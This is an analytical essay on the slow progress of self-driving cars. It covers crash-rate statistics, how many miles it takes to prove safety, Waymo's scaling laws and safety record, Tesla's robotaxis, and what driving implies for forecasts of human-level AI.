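None of this would have delayed self-driving cars much if their mistakes had done little harm. A photo program is still useful if it mislabels one picture in twenty, but a car that makes a serious error once a day is not. Human drivers also crash rarely. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, put the American rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. The estimate is one every 262,000 miles if unreported crashes are included.

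By comparison, Uber's goal in 2019 was for its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles, and it was well short of that, according to The Ringer. The two figures measure different things, because many interventions prevent nothing worse than an awkward stop, but they still differ by a factor of 20,000 to 40,000.

Putting a person in the driver's seat only partly protects against a self-driving car's mistakes. At speed, the driver may have a second or two to notice and correct a mistake, and people tend to stop paying attention when the car is nearly always right. The Tempe crash happened with a trained driver at the wheel. A company therefore can't release a mediocre self-driving car and rely on customers to catch its errors.

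### Computers small enough to carry

In the 1980s, computers were too slow. Dickmanns could not process even a small video image of 240 by 240 pixels in time, so his program looked at a few windows of 32 by 32 pixels, each less than 2% of the picture. A model of the road and the van's motion predicted where the lane edges should appear, and the program used the prediction errors to correct the model. His group insisted on about ten updates a second. At that rate, a van driving at 108 km/h would travel three metres between updates. Most other groups spent many seconds or even minutes processing each image and hoped that faster computers would make their methods fast enough. At a minute per image, a car driving at 36 km/h would travel 600 metres before its computer finished processing one image.

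Dickmanns expected microprocessors to become ten times faster every four to five years, and so a million times faster within two or three decades. He was roughly right. On-board computers had made most of that gain by the mid-2010s, but the cars still weren't ready. Slow computers are therefore a much better explanation for why the first demonstrations did not lead to products in the 1990s than for why Musk missed his deadlines.

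The limit remained, however. A car has to respond within a fraction of a second, using a computer that it can power and cool, so its makers can't install the largest network they can train. Patel guesses that the networks in cars have tens of millions of parameters, though he says he doesn't know. If he is right, they are roughly 10,000 times smaller than a large language model.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

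Even a company with a safe car would have trouble proving that the car is safe, because fatal crashes are so rare. Kalra and Paddock start from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They ask how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they could still complete a test without a death by luck. The test has to be long enough to make the chance of such luck only 5%:

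(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F)

F is 0.0000000109. The top of the fraction is about −3.00, and because F is so small, the bottom is almost exactly −F. So n is 3.00 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the best case, and with one death along the way, the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. To have a good chance of showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's cars drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and were in 11 crashes, none fatal.

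Developers also keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, miles driven with last year's version are evidence about this year's only if the changes did not make the software worse.

The calculation shows that test driving can't settle the question of deaths before launch, but companies didn't necessarily have to wait, because less serious outcomes are common enough to measure. Again assuming a perfect record, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. When Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020, it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, less than a tenth of the 275 million. Companies also used simulations and closed test tracks. The difficulty of proving safety probably slowed cautious companies and left regulators with less evidence, but building a safe car was the bigger obstacle.

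### The march of nines

Around 2013, a friend at Google's self-driving project took Andrej Karpathy on a half-hour drive around Palo Alto. The car needed no help, and Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent. He recalled the drive in a 2025 talk, which Electrek covered in *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*.

A perfect ride was much weaker evidence than it felt. If the drive was 15 miles long, a car that failed once every 1,000 miles would have completed it without trouble 98.5% of the time, and a car as safe as a human driver would have done so almost every time. Only the second kind of car was ready for the public, and Karpathy could not tell from the ride which kind he was in.

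Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first. By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

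That gives a way to estimate how long the whole job should take. Suppose a car starts with a failure every 10 miles and has to reach one every 400,000 miles, the figure Patel used in the interview for how often a human driver makes a mistake. Drivers make small mistakes far more often than that, but the number is a reasonable one for crashes, since it falls between RAND's two estimates. The improvement needed is a factor of 40,000, and the number of nines is its base-10 logarithm:

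log₁₀(400,000/10) = log₁₀(40,000) ≈ 4.6

This takes 7.7 years if reliability improves by three nines every five years, and 11.5 years if it improves by two. The last column of the table shows how much more data the car would need if the failure rate instead fell with the square root of the amount of data.

| Miles per failure | Nines gained | Years at three nines per five years | Years at two nines per five years | Data needed under the square-root rule |
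|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 4 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 100 million |
| 400,000 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 1.6 billion |

So 8 to 12 years is a fair estimate for a company that starts with a decent prototype and improves at Tesla's pace, but Musk was promising two. The table also shows how an honest engineer might make the same mistake. After two nines, the car has eliminated 99% of its original failures and most test rides go perfectly, but more than half the work remains.

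Karpathy's estimate is rough, because he was recalling an impression rather than reading from a chart. Some evidence suggests that two nines is closer to the truth than three. In June 2025, eight years after he joined Tesla, Electrek put the company's system at a few hundred miles between critical interventions. If the system started at one intervention every few miles, it had gained about two nines in eight years. However, interventions are a stricter measure than crashes, and the system was by then attempting city streets as well as highways.

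The rule that each nine takes equal work is also optimistic. If failures follow a power law, as the loss does in scaling laws, and fall with the square root of the data, a car needs 100 times as much data for each additional nine. The first nine might take a million miles of driving, the second 100 million and the third 10 billion. With the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for training text, a tenfold cut in the part of the loss caused by limited data would take more than 3,000 times as much data. Steady progress then requires exponentially growing amounts of data, and if a company adds the same amount each year, each nine will take much longer than the last.

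Tesla can't have gained its nines that way. Under the square-root rule, gaining two or three nines in five years would require 10,000 to a million times as much data, or 6 to 16 times as much each year. The number of Teslas on the road grew only about tenfold while Karpathy was there. If his recollection is roughly right, most of the improvement came from something other than the number of miles, such as better networks, more computing power for training, or a deliberate search for the rare cases the cars got wrong.

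## What got driverless taxis working, and how much of it was scale?

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Over the same years developers trained larger networks on more driving data, so it is reasonable to give scale some of the credit. But Waymo also relies on laser sensors, detailed maps, limited service areas and remote human help, none of which came from making a network larger.

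### Where the taxis run

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The fleet figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,800 cars, more than 1,200 of them around San Francisco.

California publishes the most detailed numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3% below the second quarter. Of the 33.3 million miles Waymo's cars drove in the state that quarter, 47.9% were without a passenger, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars may have been preparing to serve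 new areas.

On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city. It had already paused them in May because of construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Roadworks are common, so Waymo's failure to fix the problem in six months suggests that the cars still generalize worse than a competent driver.

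Tesla began running taxis in Texas without a safety monitor in 2026. By mid-November it offered rides around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, though its San Francisco service still had human supervision, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Some of the cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. The US road safety agency began investigating the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox also runs driverless vehicles in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate driverless taxis in large Chinese cities.

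### Are they safer than human drivers?

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. On its safety dashboard, Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The injury crashes break down as follows, regardless of who was at fault.

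| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

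The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. An earlier, peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions, including 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The dashboard's totals imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. If the estimates for human drivers are right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79 to 85% for all injury crashes and 85 to 99% for serious ones. It is harder to establish whether those estimates are right.

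The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which doesn't depend on Waymo for its conclusions, read the reports of 977 incidents that companies had filed with the government between 2021 and 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies have to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60 to 75%).

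The results for individual crash types and cities are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, 91% less often than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but it is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco.

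The results for San Francisco also depend heavily on the human benchmark. On its dashboard, Waymo assumes that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without adjustment. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is lower than either benchmark, at about a tenth of the first and half of the second.

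Insurance claims provide a check on safety that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance.

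The main objection is that Waymo chooses where its cars drive. They have stayed on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human figures in Waymo's dashboard and in Teoh and colleagues also leave out freeways, which makes the comparison fairer but means it doesn't cover the roads where Waymo has had the most trouble lately. None of the cities on the dashboard gets much snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for time of day. The results are good evidence that the cars are safer than people on these streets, but only weak evidence of how they would do in heavy snow.

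Driverless taxi crashes also injure fewer people partly because some of the taxis are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the more severe driverless crashes of several companies. Somebody was injured in 44% of the crashes when the driverless car had people in it and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but not the lower number of crashes. Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This fits the large reduction at intersections on Waymo's dashboard, and Jang's method doesn't need mileage figures from the companies.

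Deaths remain hard to assess. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no deaths. Waymo has since driven roughly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. But Waymo's dashboard doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, so its data can't be used to complete that test.

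### From separate modules to learned models

Early self-driving software divided the job into modules. One identified the cars, people and lanes in the sensor data, another located the vehicle itself on a map, and a third predicted where each road user would go. A planner then scored possible paths using rules and penalties that engineers had written, and a controller turned the best path into steering and braking.

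Engineers can test each module separately, which makes this design easier to understand and repair. But each module receives only what the previous one passes on. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the software kept discarding its record of the pedestrian's earlier movements, which left the prediction module with little data. Hand-written planning rules have the same weakness as expert systems, which is that every exception needs another rule.

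Neural networks took over perception first, in the years after AlexNet, and then much of the prediction and planning. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent model of this kind, from a Waymo team, that works a lot like a language model. Its input is five seconds of history: the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. For each of eight road users, the network assigns a probability to each small movement that road user might make next. The program picks one movement for each, adds these to the history and repeats until it has a possible version of the next 11 seconds. Every movement depends on what everyone did the moment before, so a predicted cyclist can react to a predicted car. Separate forecasts for each road user could put the cyclist and the car in the same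 place at the same time.

To drive, the model also needs a route. It generates 128 possible plans for its own car, and a formula chooses one that is close to the others, with a bonus for making progress. The car follows this plan for a tenth of a second, then the model generates a new set.

The same kind of model can make simulation more realistic. The simplest simulators replay a recording, so if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind doesn't react and hits it. Road users controlled by a learned model can brake in response. A model that predicts how a whole scene will develop is called a world model, and Baniodeh and colleagues describe their joint predictions as a simple form of one. More ambitious world models generate video of imaginary drives. Developers can use them to test a rare situation thousands of times without waiting for it to happen, but the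 simulation may also be wrong about situations unlike anything in the training data.

### Waymo's scaling laws

Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether driving models improve with scale as predictably as language models do. Their data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles driven by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and varied the compute by a factor of just over 100.

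The loss, here the error in predicting the next movement, fell as a power law as compute grew. For a given amount of compute C, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training examples D followed

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

so a team with ten times the compute should use a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many examples. For language, Hoffmann and colleagues had found that the two should grow equally. The best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same compute, which means that it needed far more examples for its size. The Waymo team suspects that this is partly because most driving is dull. A model sees endless cars going straight ahead and very few doing anything unusual.

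Small models are useful to carmakers because they can run quickly on a computer that fits in a car. Their size also suggests that, for driving, a shortage of useful data may matter more than a shortage of parameters. That data may be easier to get than it seems, since the model could learn from watching other road users. Ten miles of watching other vehicles helped as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. Waymo's sensors recorded all of these observations, so data from other cars might be less useful.

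A lower loss doesn't guarantee better driving. A model that predicts recorded drives well can still make a small error that puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it may then make a bigger one. Several earlier studies had found that better predictions didn't lead to better driving. The team therefore had its models drive a car in 30-second simulated scenarios. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more compute failed less often.

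This is probably the best public evidence that scale makes cars drive better, since the team kept the design the same and changed little except size and data. It doesn't show that scale makes cars safe enough to drive alone, because the simulated failures include excessive caution as well as collisions and can't be converted into miles per crash. The team also warns that its range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for driving in simulation. The study covered a little more than two orders of magnitude, whereas Kaplan's law for language had held over about seven.

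The curve was also starting to flatten. The models may have been approaching the limit of what anyone can predict, but the team's leading explanations are limited data, overlap between training examples, and the simplified description of the scene that the models received from the perception software. If that simplification is an important cause, it is a reason to let one network learn everything from the raw sensor data, as Tesla is trying to do.

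### What scale didn't provide

Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar, which measures how fast things are approaching and works well in the dark. A network with only camera images must infer distances. It can learn to do this quite well, but measuring distance directly removes a source of error that could otherwise take a lot of data to reduce.

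Waymo also maps an area before it carries passengers there. The map shows where the lanes and traffic lights should be, so the car's software can focus on detecting what has changed. But mapping each new city takes work, and a map helps least where workers have just moved the lanes with cones. Limiting service to set areas, which ranged from about 50 to 350 square miles in September, also lets Waymo postpone dealing with problems such as heavy snow.

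Driverless taxis also rely on remote workers, whom a car can contact when its software cannot determine what to do. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance, according to Hubbard, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The safety figures therefore describe cars with human help available. Much of the cars' reliability comes from detecting difficulty and stopping, which causes a delay but avoids a possible accident.

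This arrangement works best when few cars need help at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing and blocked traffic, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

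Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally get two. If a power cut raises that to 15 a minute, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. This happens even though the staff are working as fast as ever and each car may be able to cross the junction.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Engineers had to notice the problem and design a fix, though a model with better judgment might have needed fewer checks.

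Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years before it published its scaling laws, so careful engineering and a favourable location were enough to get started. Teoh and colleagues record that it drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year, and 20.9 million in 2024. Larger learned models may have made it much easier to add busier streets and new cities, but more cars and more money would also have increased the mileage, and no public data separates these causes. The crash comparisons don't show steady improvement. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's test cars, all of which carried a test driver, had a crash rate 64% below that of ordinary human drivers. Waymo later achieved a similar reduction, 68% in the latest study, without a driver and in far more places.

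### Tesla as a test of scale

Tesla uses cameras instead of lidar, does without Waymo's detailed maps, and trains one network to drive from camera images, using data from the millions of cars it has sold. If that works as well as Waymo's system, scale will have replaced a good deal of engineering.

The test began in earnest only this year. Tesla's taxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July and more than a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still described progress as slow. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether this included supervised miles. Going from one million to 10 million unsupervised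 miles would have taken 100,000 miles a day for three months. That is possible for a fleet of well over a thousand cars, but it is a lot for one that was still growing.

Tesla's fleet has grown. On November 17, Texas had 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos registered as driverless vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) treats the expansion to a second city as a sign that the software transfers to new places. It may be, but a company can also expand quickly by accepting more risk, and we can only distinguish these explanations by looking at the crash record.

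That record is still too short to show how often the worst crashes happen. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about two in 10 million. A car only as safe as they are would have about a 12% chance of driving that far without one. Injury crashes are more informative, because human drivers would have about 38 over the same distance. Even if all 10 million of Tesla's miles were unsupervised, Waymo had driven 27 times as far by June. A fair comparison would require Tesla to publish its unsupervised miles by place and date, and researchers to count its crashes by the same rules.

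Tesla has already shown that a car with cameras and no lidar can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which many engineers doubted. It hasn't yet shown that such a car is as safe as Waymo's. The two approaches are also hard to compare because they overlap. Waymo uses large learned models too, and Tesla also limits its service areas and started with human supervisors. The companies also drive in different cities and are expanding at different speeds, and Tesla arrived years later, when engineers knew more about training these networks.

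Tesla's bet also combines several choices that could succeed or fail separately. If its cars crash more than Waymo's, the missing lidar might be the cause, and a single large network with better sensors might still beat Waymo's design. If they do as well as Waymo's, the quality of Tesla's data or its training methods might explain the result as much as the quantity of data. A better experiment would run the same network on the same streets with and without lidar, then repeat the comparison after training on ten times the data.

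## If AI cannot yet drive everywhere, can human-level AI be near?

Nobody sells a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere and anytime a person could. Waymo's taxis stay in areas the company has mapped and still need human help. Most adults can learn to drive, so these limits are a problem for the view that human-level AI is close or already here. Rodney Brooks made this point in a May 2019 blog post, where he also predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis at the end of 2020.

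### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks reasoned roughly as follows:

- An AI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
- Cars that can do this are 30 to 50 years away, according to Chris Urmson, formerly of Google.
- Human-level AI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away.

When readers suggested altering the roads so that cars could drive themselves sooner, he answered that this was beside the point. Human-level ability includes driving on today's roads, so AI can't reach human level before it can do that.

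The argument directly challenges the 37% of respondents to a survey at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years. It has less force against the 18 experts the writer Martin Ford had interviewed for a book, whose average guess was 2099, 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. Brooks still called the experts wildly optimistic, but only because he also believed driving was "a very low bound", much easier than human-level intelligence as a whole. He had given Ford the year 2200 himself, and by then was using 2300 in his talks to show how pointless he thought such dates were.

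### Does human-level AI have to drive?

One reader asked Brooks whether an AGI would have to be able to drive, since driving seemed more like a reflex than reasoning. Brooks replied that an AI that can't do things people can be taught to do is not as general as a person. Driving is required by definition if human-level AI must do everything a competent adult can learn, but not under Greg Brockman's standard, which covers only work done on a computer.

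Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a standard in between. According to Fortune (2026), they list ten mental faculties, including perception, attention, memory, learning and social cognition, and would count a system as AGI only if it at least matched the median adult in all ten. A system with an ordinary adult's perception, attention and ability to learn ought to pass a driving course, so Brooks's premise probably holds under this definition too. Today's models have a "jagged" profile by this standard. They are better than most people at mathematics and factual recall but far worse than average at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories.

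A person or an AI can also fail a driving test for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Steve Mahan, who rode alone in Google's prototype in 2015, had human-level intelligence but couldn't drive because he was blind. Similarly, an AI might understand traffic well but fail Brooks's test because it responds two seconds too late.

### What did Urmson think was 30 to 50 years away?

Brooks took Urmson to mean that the technology for Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. He accused the reader who had posted Urmson's nearer forecasts of "mining words to find a story that is not in them".

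Urmson's words mostly support the reader. In The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he expected small-scale deployments within five years, after which the technology would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". The 30 to 50 years was the time until the cars were everywhere. In a Slate interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he said the early deployments would involve a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles and prove "that the technology actually works". He had drawn the same distinction between early and widespread use a year earlier, in *Five questions for autonomous car pioneer Chris Urmson* (2018). Asked whether driverless cars would be in widespread use by 2019, he said no, but he thought there would probably be places where his son could get around without driving.

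So Urmson was mainly forecasting how fast the cars would spread. In the Verge interview, he also grouped Levels 4 and 5 together as the point when a passenger can sleep, and gave no separate date for Level 5. Even technologies that work spread slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

His forecast to Slate was about right, since Waymo had a fleet of that size by 2025. Brooks was right that there would not be tens of thousands of driverless cars by 2021. But he also expected Urmson's timetable to hold only in places that had modified their roads, and Waymo's taxis already run on ordinary streets. The taxis also meet the three conditions Brooks set for a real driverless taxi: they have no safety driver, passengers choose their destination and pay, and they drive in normal traffic.

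Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, replies that people have changed what they mean by "self-driving car", from a family car that would take its owner anywhere to a taxi service. He also objects that people still do part of the work. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. These are fair points about Level 5, but his judgment of the companies has been less reliable. In the same post he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and by November Tesla was running driverless taxis in eight cities.

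Seven and a half years after Brooks's post, Level 5 self-driving still does not exist, so no AI can yet do everything a person can learn to do. But without Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years, we can't tell from this argument how long that will take.

### Would a better date for driving settle the matter?

Suppose somebody had a careful forecast for Level 5. Brooks's logic would still hold, since a system that can do everything people can do can also drive. But the same logic means that the chance of Level 5 by a given date must be at least as high as the chance of human-level AI. Say an engineer gives driving software a 10% chance of reaching Level 5 by 2035, and a colleague gives human-level AI a 40% chance by the same date. The colleague must then give Level 5 at least a 40% chance. The engineer's 10% counts against the colleague's forecast only if it already allows for the possibility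 that a human-level AI does the driving. Urmson was talking about the car business, and in these interviews he gave no sign that he had considered that possibility.

Human-level AI could exist for some time before anyone could buy a Level 5 car. A company with an AI that could drive anywhere would still have to fit it into a car, test it on the road and persuade regulators to approve it, which could take years.

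Most people who cite self-driving cars argue more loosely that whatever slowed driving will also slow other kinds of work. That is true only if the other systems are built in similar ways and face similar limits.

### Why cars might lag behind other AI

The slow progress of self-driving cars in the 2010s may be weak evidence about current AI methods, because the modules and hand-written rules of early driving software had little in common with language models. This argument has some merit, but it has grown weaker as Waymo and Tesla have come to rely on large learned models too without reaching Level 5. Poor cameras may explain some of Tesla's earlier failures, since for years their resolution was only 1.2 megapixels, but Waymo's cars have had laser sensors and radar as well.

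The computer in the car is a more lasting limit. A commenter on *Self driving car bets* (2023), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, estimated how much energy a larger one would use. Tesla's chip used 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, which is less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that drew ten times as much power would use about 6.5% of the battery, which a driver might accept, but one that drew a hundred times as much would use about 65%. Memory is also limited. A recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most 16 billion parameters at one byte each, a small fraction of the number in a large language model.

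Self-driving cars also can't reason at length before acting, as language models now do before answering, because a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre and a half in a minute.

Sceptics can reasonably reply to the hardware argument that Tesla could put a $100,000 computer in a few test cars, and would have good reason to show them off if they then drove almost perfectly. Tesla hasn't shown any such cars. But this is only weak evidence that network size isn't the main obstacle, because the company may not want to spend its training budget on a network that none of its customers' cars could run.

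Reliability is probably the most important difference. Americans drive an average of 526,000 miles between reported crashes. A driving program that averages 25 mph and makes a new plan ten times a second would make about 760 million plans over that distance. Most of those plans are nearly identical, and the program can often correct a bad one a tenth of a second later, but it has to get through all of them without a serious mistake, and it can't go back and try again.

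Christiano argues that most jobs aren't like driving, which depends unusually heavily on vigilance because most minutes are easy and the rare exciting ones matter most. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and think about their code before anyone uses it. He made this argument shortly after losing a series of bets that driverless ride-hailing would reach ten American cities by July 2023.

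An unreliable AI can be useful if its answers can be checked. Suppose that an AI solves a kind of problem half the time and that a test always recognises a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is about one in a thousand. In practice the gain is often smaller, since METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent tends to fail the same tasks again. Even if every attempt at a programming problem fails, the programmer has lost only some time and money, whereas a single driving error at the wrong moment may kill someone.

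### Two objections to these replies

Andrej Karpathy thinks software is more like driving than this suggests. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he distinguished "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a program without looking closely at the code, from production software that companies and their customers depend on. A single mistake in production software can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He argued that the harm from a failure is almost unbounded, so production software, like a self-driving car, needs to go from 99% reliability to 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on.

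Karpathy is right that the stakes can be as high in software as in driving. But engineers can release new code to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This doesn't help much with security holes, which may go unnoticed until someone exploits them. His objection therefore seems strongest for code that attackers will study, and weaker for an internal tool or a statistical analysis that somebody will check. It is a reason to expect companies to keep people in charge of important systems for longer, even if AI writes most of the code.

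The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if general models are now so capable, one of them should be able to drive. The appeal of a general system is that nobody has to build a new one for each task. In 2019 two AI researchers disagreed about whether driving needed that kind of generality, in posts that a reader quoted under Brooks's article. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI believed that data from Tesla's half a million cars should cover every case. François Chollet, then at Google, replied that no realistic amount of data covers everything a car can encounter. If Chollet is right, a car has to cope with situations unlike any in its training data, which a general intelligence should be good at.

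Part of the reason AI cannot yet drive everywhere may be that a general model is too large and slow for a car. John McCarthy replied to Hans Moravec that a program held back only by speed should still work slowly. A researcher could apply this test to driving with a simulator that pauses for as long as the model needs to make each decision. If the model drove well through thousands of unfamiliar scenes, the remaining problem would be to make it smaller and faster, but the limits of the car's computer could not explain bad driving in the simulator.

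### Moravec's paradox

Brooks assumed that driving is among the easier things people do. Moravec gave a reason to doubt this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

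He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are bad at it, while seeing feels easy because the brain does an enormous amount of unconscious processing. People who judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them will therefore underestimate how hard seeing is and overestimate how hard algebra is.

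Erdil (2024) makes the idea more precise in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He expects a skill to be hard to automate if it is old and was also very valuable for survival and reproduction. Age alone isn't enough, since basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. As a rough test, he suggests comparing the best people with average ones after the same amount of training, because natural selection should have left little variation in skills it worked on hard. For example, some mathematicians are ten times more productive than others, but nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient than anyone else's.

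From this, Erdil predicted that AI would automate mathematics, research and software engineering before plumbing, car repair and surgery. He expected teachers and pharmacists to be easier to automate than mechanics, because the difficulty depends on how much dexterity and perception a job requires, not on whether someone has to be present. So far AI has made much faster progress in mathematics and programming than in plumbing. But the prediction wasn't especially bold, because models were already good at mathematics and programming by December 2024.

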